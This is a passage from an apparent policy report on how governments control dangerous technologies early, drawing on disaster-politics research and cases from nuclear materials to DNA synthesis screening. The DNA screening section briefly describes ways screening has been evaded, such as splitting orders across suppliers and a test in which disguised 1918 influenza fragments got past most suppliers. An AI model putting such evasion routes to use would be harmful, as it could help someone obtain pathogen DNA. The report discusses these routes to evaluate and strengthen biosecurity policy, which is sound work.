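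The case for delaying adoption depends on how people learn about the harm. If the evidence comes from laboratory tests, a government can wait for it while few people use the technology. If the evidence comes mainly from use, slower adoption also means slower learning, and faster adoption could be better as long as a government can reverse it. Gans (2024), who also studies the best speed of adoption when harms are uncertain, warns about the harm done by legal uncertainty. After an extension of product liability became possible, patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent. This is a reason to count lost innovation among the harms of control, though fewer patents need not mean an equal loss to patients.

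Developers may also know more than the government and have little reason to share bad news. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that does best in the worst case, when the regulator can't predict what a developer will learn. The policy they find resembles a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a new product within limits the regulator sets. It distorts the developer's decisions as little as possible, so a developer who discovers a serious problem still has a reason to stop.

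Gradual adoption and sandboxes are useful when limited use reveals a danger without causing too much harm. This is likely with faulty products, which fail when ordinary customers use them. It is less likely with deliberate misuse, because most companies and customers in a supervised trial don't want to cause harm. Years of safe use by a thousand cooperative companies would reveal little about what one hostile user might do with the same system after its release.

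## Studies of voters, attention and legislators

An agency that wants to act early still needs money and powers from elected politicians, who may win more votes by helping people after harm occurs than by preventing it. The evidence on this comes mostly from natural disasters. It may apply imperfectly to misuse, which is deliberate, but researchers can study thousands of disasters, with records of what governments spent before and after them.

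### Do voters reward prevention?

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly every American county. They collected data on disaster damage and on federal spending on relief and preparedness in the three years before each election. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness included flood control and hurricane planning. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, about one-sixteenth as much.

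The researchers compared each county with itself over time and removed nationwide swings. When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on votes, although it was very good value.

| Step in the calculation | Result |
|---|---|
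| Cost of 1 percent more preparedness over two election cycles | $6.7 million |
| Damage avoided in the next cycle (0.105 percent of $47 billion) | $49.4 million |
| Damage avoided per dollar in that cycle | $7.37 |
| The same, adding all later cycles, each worth about a third less than the one before | About $15 |

The often-repeated $15 figure is uncertain. The margin of error on the 0.105 percent alone gives a range of roughly $3 to $27, though even $3 would be a good return. The $15 is also an average, and the next dollar would probably save less, because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first.

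Healy and Malhotra concluded that "voters seem interested only in the cure." They found little sign that this was due to short memories, since relief in the final year before an election won about as many votes as relief spread over three years. The recipient mattered more than the timing, as relief paid directly to individuals won votes but relief for shared needs such as clearing debris did not. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals, so we can't tell from the study whether voters would reward prevention money paid directly to them.

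### Three replies

Even perfectly rational voters might discourage spending on prevention. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a model in which voters know that politicians spend too little on prevention, re-elect them anyway, and would punish anyone who spent more. They would do so because they can't tell whether a project is needed, and a corrupt politician can profit from one that isn't.

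Suppose that a fifth of politicians are corrupt and always build flood defences, while the honest ones build only when the defences are needed, which is 10 percent of the time. Then of every 100 politicians, 20 corrupt ones and 8 honest ones build. A voter who sees construction and knows nothing else should conclude that the politician is probably corrupt. Honest politicians who want to keep their jobs therefore have a reason not to build, even when the defences are needed.

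Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, found some support for the idea that voters doubt prevention rather than dislike it. In 2018, 810 people in flood-prone southern Malawi each chose between two imaginary candidates six times. They rewarded effort on relief more than effort on preparedness. But when they learned that a candidate's plan had limited the damage, they valued that about as much as a donation of relief money. Suspicion of corruption didn't seem to explain the doubts, but participants were told whether each candidate had been convicted of corruption, so the experiment did not directly test the model.

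The second reply is that voters lack information. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. Without any prompting, the median answer was $48 million for preparedness, a far larger share than the federal government gives it. Some respondents first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. On average, they gave only about $5 million more to preparedness, an increase of 12 percent.

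The third reply is that voters already want prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69 percent would put prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent would do the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. The survey then described governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

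People may say such things to seem responsible, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 statewide referendums since 1990 in which a legislature had asked voters to approve spending on disaster prevention alone. Nine of the 11 passed, or 82 percent, compared with 75 percent of all referendums of this type. If one more had failed, the rate would have been 73 percent, so we can conclude only that these measures did about as well as others.

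These findings can fit with Healy and Malhotra's if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. People taking a survey are told what the governor did, but most voters never learn who paid for a flood wall that held. Healy and Malhotra's finding that even the largest preparedness projects won no votes counts against this explanation, though they had no measure of news coverage. They also report some evidence for the explanation from a federal programme called Project Impact, which gave 57 communities well-publicised grants of $500,000 or $1 million. The president's party did 1.9 percent better in those counties than elsewhere, relative to the previous election. Other differences between the counties could explain that result.

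Legislators seem to misjudge their voters as well. Research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, summarised in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, found that voters wanted more spending on both preparedness and relief, but legislators assumed they cared more about relief. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, says he thinks a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, both parties support it and officials explain why it is needed. These conditions are hard to meet, but the evidence suggests that politicians have more room to act early than they believe.

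### Focusing events

Public attention could still determine when they use that room. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984, as part of a theory of how problems reach the political agenda. He argued that change becomes likely when attention to a problem, a worked-out proposal and a favourable political mood come together. Statistics are often not enough to draw attention to a problem, and a disaster can help. The theory fits the Colonial Pipeline attack well, because officials already had a list of proposals.

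In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and defined focusing events precisely enough to measure them. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and officials at almost the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand which will have much effect. Robocalls almost never qualify, because they cause billions of small annoyances a year that show up only as a statistic.

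*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reviews what usually follows disasters. Many change nothing, and a single event often has less effect than several similar ones. New laws may just put more money into existing programmes. But some events matter a great deal, such as the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, which ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

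Public concern can fade quickly. In late 2006, a year after Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, Healy and Malhotra report, only 2 percent of voters there put flood protection first. The first figure counts people's top two priorities and the second only their top concern, so the real fall was probably smaller, but this difference is unlikely to explain all of it.

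### Mass shootings and gun laws

Case studies of focusing events also have a selection problem. Researchers tend to pick disasters that people remember, and people often remember them because a law followed. Researchers rarely include events after which nothing changed, such as the spread of fake pictures of Taylor Swift, which led to no federal law that year.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, reduced this problem by first listing every American mass shooting from 1989 to 2014 that met a fixed definition. At least four people had to die, three of them with no family or romantic tie to the killer, and the shooting could not be part of another crime such as a robbery. The researchers gathered 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all 50 states, then compared the change in each state after a shooting with the change in other states over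 the same period.

| Outcome in the year after a mass shooting | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | Up 15 percent, or 2.4 bills in an average state |
| Laws loosening gun control, Republican legislature | Up 115 percent |
| Laws loosening gun control, Democratic legislature | No significant effect |
| Laws tightening gun control, either party | No significant effect |

Mass shootings accounted for only 0.13 percent of gun deaths. Luca and colleagues estimate that it would take about 125 ordinary gun murders to prompt as many bills as one death in a mass shooting, though they stress that this figure is imprecise. More television coverage was also associated with more bills, but the deadliest shootings get the most coverage, so it is hard to separate the effect of coverage from that of the death toll.

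This is strong evidence that legislators respond to vivid events out of proportion to the harm, but much weaker evidence that they respond with the controls victims might want, since the clearest change in law went the other way. The party in power seems to have used the attention to do what it already favoured.

The study can't detect a national reaction, because that would affect the comparison states as well. The people who classified the laws disagreed about almost half of them, so the estimates for tightening laws are imprecise. The study also counts only bills and laws, while most of the delay in dealing with robocalls and ransomware came after the laws were in place.

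### Concentrated and scattered interests

The economist Mancur Olson worked out the theory behind the political economy explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule would save each of 10 million people $5 and cost five companies $4 million each. The public would gain $50 million and the companies would lose $20 million. But few people would spend a week campaigning to save $5, especially since they would save the same amount if the rule passed without their help, so the companies may still block the rule.

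The political scientist James Q. Wilson extended this idea in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) by asking who a policy burdens as well as who it benefits.

| | A few gain | Many gain |
|---|---|---|
| **A few pay** | Organised groups fight each other, as record companies and internet providers did | The policy needs a skilled advocate or a scandal, as with robocall rules that burden phone companies |
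| **Many pay** | The few usually get their way quietly | The policy depends on broad public opinion |

Strict controls on AI developers would mostly belong in the top right box, where a few companies bear the costs and the public benefits. Wilson thought such policies could pass. The car safety law of 1966 passed despite the industry's resistance after Ralph Nader, a consumer advocate, publicised the dangers.

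The gun study gives Olson's theory some support. Luca and colleagues cite research that groups favouring gun control had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership. The laws that followed shootings mostly suited the better-organised side. But Republican voters and politicians also tended to want looser laws, so lobbying may not have been the cause. Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters reward payments to individuals also fits the theory, because a direct payment concentrates the benefit.

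Olson's argument is about who will do the work of lobbying, so California's 2006 vote on flood defences is only weak evidence against it. In Los Angeles County, 67 percent of voters approved a bond of about $4 billion, although most of the money would protect people hundreds of miles away, but marking a ballot takes almost no effort. The Oil Pollution Act is a better counterexample because it passed even though oil companies were rich and well organised, though it took a disaster to get it passed.

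### The tragedy of the uncommons

A danger that has never occurred has no focusing event at all. In a 2016 article, "The Tragedy of the Uncommons", the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argued that this leads societies to neglect the worst risks. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People learn to manage common harms from experience. Frequent car crashes, for example, lead to seat belts and better roads.
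2. The rarest catastrophes supply no experience, so people find them hard to picture and governments can't learn by trial and error.
3. Other reactions make this worse. People feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows, and the threat of punishment means little if the courts might not survive.
4. Societies therefore neglect the rarest catastrophes, even when their expected harm is the largest.

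For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an event that kills 100 million people has an expected toll of 100,000 deaths a year. That is more than twice the number who die on American roads, but in most years the event would kill no one. Wiener concludes that being unable to learn from experience is a better reason for precaution than uncertainty alone.

Bechtel and Mannino found that people who had lived through disasters, or whose counties had suffered them, did not favor preparedness more than other people did. If individuals learn so little even from common harms, the difference between what they learn from common and rare harms is smaller than Wiener supposes. Governments can still learn when individual voters don't, as the law on oil spills suggests, but a harm that is catastrophic the first time it occurs would deprive them of that chance.

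Public opinion on AI is a partial test of Wiener's argument, which implies that people will worry little about an AI catastrophe, because none has happened, and that experts will worry more than the public. In a YouGov poll of June 2025, however, 43 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 51 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, compared with 15 percent of AI experts. Pew's question covers jobs, privacy and much else, so the answers don't measure views about catastrophe alone. The YouGov result is stronger evidence against the argument, although films and news stories may have made this catastrophe unusually easy to imagine.

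Most Americans also want the government to act. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 percent favoured rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. But when Gallup asked Americans that year to name the country's most important problem, about 1 percent or less named technology of any kind, far fewer than named the economy, immigration or the government. So Wiener seems to have been wrong, at least in this case, that people can't worry about a catastrophe they have never seen, but closer to right about its low political priority.

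Opinion may have shifted since 2025, and a serious AI incident short of catastrophe could shift it further. If the disaster research is a guide, legislators may already have more public support for early controls than they realise, but they have less reason to expect voters to reward them for preventing a catastrophe.

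## Dangers that were controlled before misuse spread

Governments have sometimes controlled a dangerous technology while its misuse was still rare, or before anyone had misused it. These cases, which a list of famous failures leaves out, help test whether late enforcement is inevitable. In each case, it matters what prompted the controls, who paid for them, and whether anyone enforced them.

### Nuclear materials

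The United States took control of nuclear material before any private person could have made a weapon from it. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, a year after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The act made the federal government the sole owner of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. It also created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to run the plants that produced this material. Companies could not own it until 1964.

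The bombings had already shown what the technology could do, so Congress was not acting on a forecast alone. It also met little resistance from business. The government had paid for the plants, so no existing industry stood to lose customers. Making bomb material took enormous factories, which gave the government an obvious point of control.

Enforcement of nuclear controls was looser than the law suggests. In 1965 a company in Apollo, Pennsylvania, that processed uranium for naval reactors could not account for roughly 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Investigators never settled whether someone had stolen it or the plant had lost it in processing. Most of the detailed rules for guarding such material against theft came in the following decade. Since the early 1990s, police have recovered stolen bomb-grade material in about 20 known cases, usually in small amounts.

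No private group is known to have built a nuclear weapon. Controls have worked much less well against governments. The Soviet Union, helped by spies in the American programme, tested a bomb in 1949, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons.

### Plague by mail order

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with ties to the white-supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a non-profit supplier in Maryland, using the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. The supplier's staff became suspicious only when he telephoned to ask why the order was taking so long. Police later found the vials, unopened, in his car. Possessing plague bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over the false statements in his order. He received 18 months' probation.

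Congress closed part of the gap in April 1996. Under rules that took effect a year later, laboratories had to register with the government before sending or receiving any pathogen or toxin on an official list of "select agents", and had to document each transfer.

Harris had hurt nobody, and his order was not the only reason for the pathogen rules. In March 1995 a Japanese cult had released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, and in April a truck bomb had killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. The rules were a small part of an antiterrorism act that Congress passed mainly in response to that bombing. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon had poisoned salad bars with salmonella bought from a medical supplier, and 751 people fell ill, but that attack led to no such rules. The timing of Harris's order and the fear of plague seem to have mattered more than the number of victims.

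The 1996 law covered transfers but not possession, so a laboratory that already held anthrax did not have to tell the government unless it shipped some. Congress extended the rules to possession, with background checks, only after someone mailed letters containing anthrax in 2001 and killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was an Army scientist who worked with anthrax lawfully, so the 1996 rules would not have stopped him.

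Laboratories bore the cost of the select agent rules, and some destroyed their samples rather than keep them under guard. The government has enforced the rules. In 2007 it suspended Texas A&M University's work with select agents because the university had not reported infections among its staff, and the university later paid $1 million. But the rules apply only to listed agents. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that no overarching federal law on biological safety and security has enforceable penalties beyond those of the select agent programme.

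### Copiers that refuse banknotes

Good colour copiers threatened to let office workers counterfeit banknotes, which had once taken a skilled printer. A National Research Council committee warned the U.S. Treasury about this in 1985, when few people had access to such machines. American notes gained a security thread and tiny printing in the early 1990s, and a group of central banks began working together on the problem in 1993.

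Many banknotes now carry a pattern of small rings, and colour copiers block copying when they detect it. In 2003 Adobe added software to its image editor, Photoshop, that stopped it from opening pictures of some banknotes. The central banks supplied the software, and no American law required Adobe to use it. The measure cost manufacturers little, there were few of them, and almost none of their income came from counterfeiters.

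This control on copiers and software works without anyone having to catch an offender, but people can avoid it by using other software. Fakes made with digital equipment rose from about 1 percent of the counterfeit notes passed in the United States in 1995 to around 40 percent by the early 2000s. But counterfeits remained rare, at about one note in 10,000 by the Treasury's 2006 estimate. Watermarks and threads must account for some of that success, so it is hard to say how much the control on copiers and software contributed.

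### WarGames and the computer crime law

In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager with a home computer dials into a military system and almost starts a nuclear war. President Reagan watched it the weekend it opened. According to *Dark Territory* (2016), a history by the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether this could really happen. A week later, the general told him that the problem was much worse than he thought.

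Real events added to the film's influence. That summer the FBI identified a group of Milwaukee teenagers who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Members of Congress watched a clip from the film at a hearing. Legislators already had a starting point, because a senator had proposed a federal computer crime law in 1977 without success. Congress passed such a law in October 1984 and broadened it in 1986.

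This law came early, but prosecutors brought hardly any cases under the 1984 version. The first person convicted by a jury under the 1986 version was Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program had disabled thousands of computers in 1988. He was sentenced to probation. Hacking later became common despite the law, and very few reported cases led to an arrest.

The law probably passed easily because it placed few demands on anyone except hackers. It did not require computer makers to build safer products, and it funded few new investigators. Passing the law early also left its wording vague. Courts disagreed for decades about what it meant to exceed authorised access to a computer, until the Supreme Court narrowed the phrase's meaning in 2021.

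### Hijacking and fertiliser bombs

A government can pass a law against a misuse quickly and still not use an obvious chokepoint to prevent it. Congress made aircraft hijacking a federal crime in September 1961, four months after the first hijacking of an American airliner. Every passenger passed through a gate, so airlines could have searched them all. The airlines resisted because they feared the cost and the effect on customers, and from 1969 they searched only a few passengers who fitted a behavioural profile. Hijackers seized or tried to seize more than 130 American aircraft between 1968 and 1972.

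In November 1972 three hijackers threatened to crash an airliner into a nuclear reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Within a month the government ordered airlines to screen every passenger and bag, starting on January 5, 1973. American hijackings fell from more than two dozen in 1972 to one or two in 1973. Screening was not the only cause of the drop, because Cuba, where many hijackers had fled, agreed in February 1973 to prosecute or return them. In a 1978 study, the economist William Landes estimated that without mandatory screening and the higher risk of capture that came with it, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings from 1973 to 1976 than the 11 that occurred.

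Ammonium nitrate is a fertiliser that can also serve as an explosive. The Oklahoma City bombers bought about two tons of it from a farm cooperative under a false name. Congress did not order the government to regulate sales until December 2007, more than twelve years later. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security proposed registering buyers and sellers and checking them against a terrorist watch list, but it had not issued final rules by early 2025. A separate programme required security at sites that stored large amounts of dangerous chemicals, including ammonium nitrate, but Congress let it expire in July 2023. The European Union has barred the general public from buying concentrated ammonium nitrate since 2021, though farmers still can.

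Salience explains the delay in controlling fertiliser poorly, because few events in American history have been more vivid than the Oklahoma City bombing. Political economy explains it better. Thousands of local dealers sell fertiliser, farmers dislike paperwork, and the people whom controls would protect do not know that they would be the victims. The department responsible may also lack capacity, since it has taken more than a decade over one rule.

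### How a supplier checks a DNA order

DNA synthesis is the most complete current example of early control. A customer sends a company a sequence of nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA and RNA, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. This is routine in medical research, but it could also let someone get around the select agent rules by building a virus instead of buying one. In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook, New York, showed that this was possible by making infectious poliovirus from commercially ordered pieces.

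Screening is meant to stop a dangerous order before it leaves the supplier. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe how the usual procedure developed. It works roughly like this:

1. **Customer check.** The supplier verifies who the customer is and looks for warning signs, such as an unusual payment method or a stated purpose that doesn't fit the customer's job.
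2. **Sequence check.** Software compares the order, and the proteins it could encode, with databases of known organisms. It flags the order if the closest match is a controlled pathogen or toxin.
3. **Expert review.** A specialist looks at the flagged order and accepts it, rejects it or asks for more information.
4. **Follow-up.** The supplier asks what the material is for and whether the customer is doing legitimate research. If doubts remain, it can refuse the order and contact the FBI.
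5. **Records.** The supplier keeps the details for several years so that investigators can trace an order later.

The third step costs the most. Making DNA has become much cheaper but hiring experts has not, so screening takes up a growing share of a supplier's costs.

### From a voluntary code to a condition of funding

DNA suppliers wrote the first rules. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order, for delivery to a house in London, a 78-letter fragment of the smallpox genome, which has about 185,000 letters. Scientists had helped choose a fragment that posed as little danger as possible. The story revealed that many suppliers did not always screen their orders, and seven companies formed a consortium that summer.

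In 2009 the industry almost adopted a cheaper standard, when two of the largest suppliers proposed replacing expert review with an automatic check against a fixed list. Critics said this was weaker than what many companies already did, and the two withdrew the plan within months. That November they joined three others in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol kept review by human experts. The U.S. government's own guidance, issued in October 2010, was also voluntary.

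In December 2006, an official advisory board recommended mandatory standards and a rule that federally funded scientists buy only from suppliers that followed them. Officials preferred guidance because it was easier to update and needed no regulator. The White House did not make screening a condition of federal research money until its framework of April 2024, more than seventeen years after the board's recommendation.

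| | 2010 guidance | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Condition of federal life-science funding, due from April 2025 | Condition of federal life-science funding, in full force from October 2027 |
| Shortest dangerous sequence that suppliers should detect | 200 letters | 200 letters, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 letters |
| Proof that a supplier screens | None | The supplier's own statement | Screening system verified by a federal agency |
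| Benchtop machines that make DNA | Not covered | Sales covered | Machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |

The framework had little time to have any effect. Its first requirements were due to take effect on April 26, 2025, and nine days later President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. They missed that deadline by 15 months. Several scientists told Epstein and colleagues that, in the meantime, they were unsure which rules applied to them.

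The White House issued the replacement on November 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* gives the details. Anyone who receives federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards and test the systems by trying to get dangerous orders past them.

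The penalties fall mainly on the buyer. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. False claims of compliance can also bring a lawsuit under the law against defrauding the government. These penalties give universities strong reasons to police their own staff, so the government may not need many inspectors.

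### What the new policy misses

The policy applies only to people who take federal money, so it probably wouldn't cover someone planning an attack. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of research on human pathogens in the United States receives no federal money. Many suppliers will probably screen everyone, since running two systems is a nuisance, but a supplier whose customers are all privately funded has no duty to screen.

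NIST may lack the money for its duties, which the policy makes "subject to the availability of funding". In July 2026 the House passed a separate bill on screening standards, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. As introduced, that bill would have set aside $5 million a year for the work. If NIST is slow to verify screening systems, suppliers will have nothing to be certified against, and this will be another example of enforcement delayed by an agency's limited capacity.

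Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worries that someone could split a DNA order across several suppliers so that none of them sees enough of it to be alarmed. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not the many that laboratories already own. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins. Gronvall also notes that scientists can alter existing DNA in many ways without ordering any. 王 (2026) relays both experts' comments from *Science* in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

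Some of these gaps had already appeared in the voluntary system. In 2024 Esvelt and two colleagues reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent them disguised pieces of DNA from which a skilled laboratory could have reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. Twelve of those companies belonged to the IGSC. The IGSC called the test misleading because the suppliers knew that the orders came from people connected with well-known MIT laboratories. That is a reasonable objection to any claim that a stranger could have obtained the same DNA, but a weaker defence of the sequence checks, which are supposed to flag a dangerous order whoever places it.

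Some of screening's strongest supporters also doubt how long it will work. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) wrote *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that campaigns for screening. They welcomed the new policy, but they report that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, because ways of joining short pieces of DNA have improved. They also know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

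### Bills in Congress, and rules abroad

Two bills would extend screening to the whole American market. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would cover everyone who sells people in the United States synthetic DNA or the machines that make it. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules, which would include surprise tests of suppliers and a shared system for detecting split orders. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill in January 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

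PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists the House bill as introduced on August 31 and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Both bills were still pending in mid-November. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce these unless they pass by early January 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which supports them, is already asking for a combined version early in the next Congress.

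Other governments have not gone much further.

| | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Guidance for suppliers and users, October 2024 | Voluntary; ministers were considering a law in August 2026 |
| European Union | Biotech Act, with screening by all suppliers and fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide revenue | Proposed December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill, with mandatory screening | Stalled over its rules on genetically modified organisms |

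*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes the European and New Zealand plans. EU ministers first debated the Biotech Act in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. The information about Britain comes from people familiar with the discussions, whom Bloomberg quoted in The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). One option in Britain is to amend existing laws to make suppliers check customers and report suspicious orders.

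National rules have limited reach. Only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). But Americans buy perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers that want their business would have to follow American rules. Mehta and Hopkins think a rule covering the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. The November policy must reach fewer orders, because it leaves out private buyers.

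### Why screening advanced without an attack

Nobody is known to have attacked people with a pathogen built from ordered DNA. Mehta and Hopkins explain the progress against this danger with Kingdon's theory of how problems reach the political agenda. A detailed proposal had existed since 2006, and both the Biden and Trump administrations saw the problem as a national security issue.

Demonstrations gave officials concrete events to respond to, as a disaster usually does. They included the poliovirus experiment, the smallpox fragment, the influenza test and a 2018 paper in which a Canadian team described building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. The lead scientist behind the poliovirus experiment said he had meant it as a warning. The anthrax letters and the COVID-19 pandemic had also made biological threats easier to imagine, so officials were not acting on a forecast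 alone.

The suppliers' attitude was probably just as important. Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks all endorsed the Senate bill, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026). They had several reasons to want regulation:

- One attack with mail-order DNA would frighten customers and governments away from the whole industry.
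- Companies that pay for screening have to compete with companies that don't.
- A badly written law could be worse for them. In December 2004 Congress made it a crime, punishable by 25 years to life, to build smallpox without permission. Its definition was so broad that it arguably covered the virus used in the smallpox vaccine, and suppliers feared committing a serious felony by accident.

DNA suppliers lose little revenue by refusing would-be terrorists, whereas small phone companies can depend on robocalls for their income. Screening also costs fairly little compared with the harm it may prevent. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent, although any such figure depends on a guess about how likely an attack is. Large suppliers may also welcome rules that small rivals would struggle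 to afford, but *Competitive Compliance* argues that free screening software has brought the cost down.

AI companies joined the effort in June 2026, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). In the letter, which appears in full in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), the signatories warned that AI might erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of most people's reach. Senator Jon Ossoff quoted that warning three weeks later in a letter to the White House about the risks of DNA synthesis (Ossoff 2026).

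The support is genuine, but these companies gave up little by offering it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the November policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on AI developers. Anthropic's chief executive has also called for mandatory outside testing of AI models, which would be a real burden on his own company, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation.

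Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on screening between 2022 and early 2026, compared with three from 2006 to 2018. Those totals can overstate the progress, because 13 of the 18 were reports, letters or bills. The new policy reaches full force in October 2027, 25 years after the poliovirus experiment. The government did not act quickly, and screening counts as early because building a virus stayed difficult for that long.

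### What the early cases have in common

| Case | What prompted action | Who paid | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear materials | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | The federal government | Strict on ownership, loose on theft until the 1970s |
| Dangerous pathogens | Harris's order and the attacks of 1995 | Laboratories | Transfers from 1997, possession after 2001 |
| Banknote copying | Forecasts about colour copiers | Central banks and a few manufacturers | Built into the machines |
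| Computer crime | A film and some teenage hackers | Almost nobody | Very little for years |
| DNA synthesis | Demonstrations by scientists and a journalist | Suppliers and their customers | Voluntary until the 2026 policy takes effect |
| Hijacking (late) | More than 130 hijackings in five years | Airlines and passengers | Nearly universal from 1973 |
| Ammonium nitrate (late) | Oklahoma City bombing | Dealers and farmers would have | No final rule by early 2025 |

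Early computer crime law failed to keep misuse rare, so it doesn't belong with the successes. The other four early cases share several conditions. Misuse depended on a material or machine that came from a limited number of suppliers. The government paid for the controls itself, or those who had to pay found the cost small or expected to gain from the rules. Someone had shown concretely what could go wrong. Misuse was also still hard enough that officials had years to act, except perhaps with copiers, which were spreading quickly.

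The contrasts suggest that the first two conditions matter most. Airlines controlled an ideal chokepoint for stopping hijackers but did not want to pay for using it. A terrible event had demonstrated the danger of ammonium nitrate, but far too many businesses sold it. This pattern fits the political economy explanation better than the other two. The demonstrations also suggest amending the salience explanation, since officials may need a vivid event but it doesn't have to be a disaster.

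Seven cases can't establish this. Four conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 16 ways, so most combinations have no example among the seven. The cases were also chosen because they are well known, and the conditions were picked after looking at the cases. Some early controls failed for other reasons. For example, the Supreme Court struck down the 1996 ban on synthetic child-abuse images. Other controls may have wasted money on preventing something that was never going to happen, and few people write histories of such precautions.

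A lack of incidents may also be due to luck, as it may have been after the 1970s limits on gene splicing. If the chance of a serious attack with mail-order pathogens were 2 percent each year and the controls had no effect, there would still be about a 55 percent chance of going thirty years without an attack.

The cases do support the narrower claim that late enforcement is not inevitable, because governments and companies acted on at least some of these dangers before misuse became common. Nobody knows how often they manage this, because nobody has a complete enough list of dangerous technologies.

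## How fast dangerous AI capabilities spread, and what warning there is

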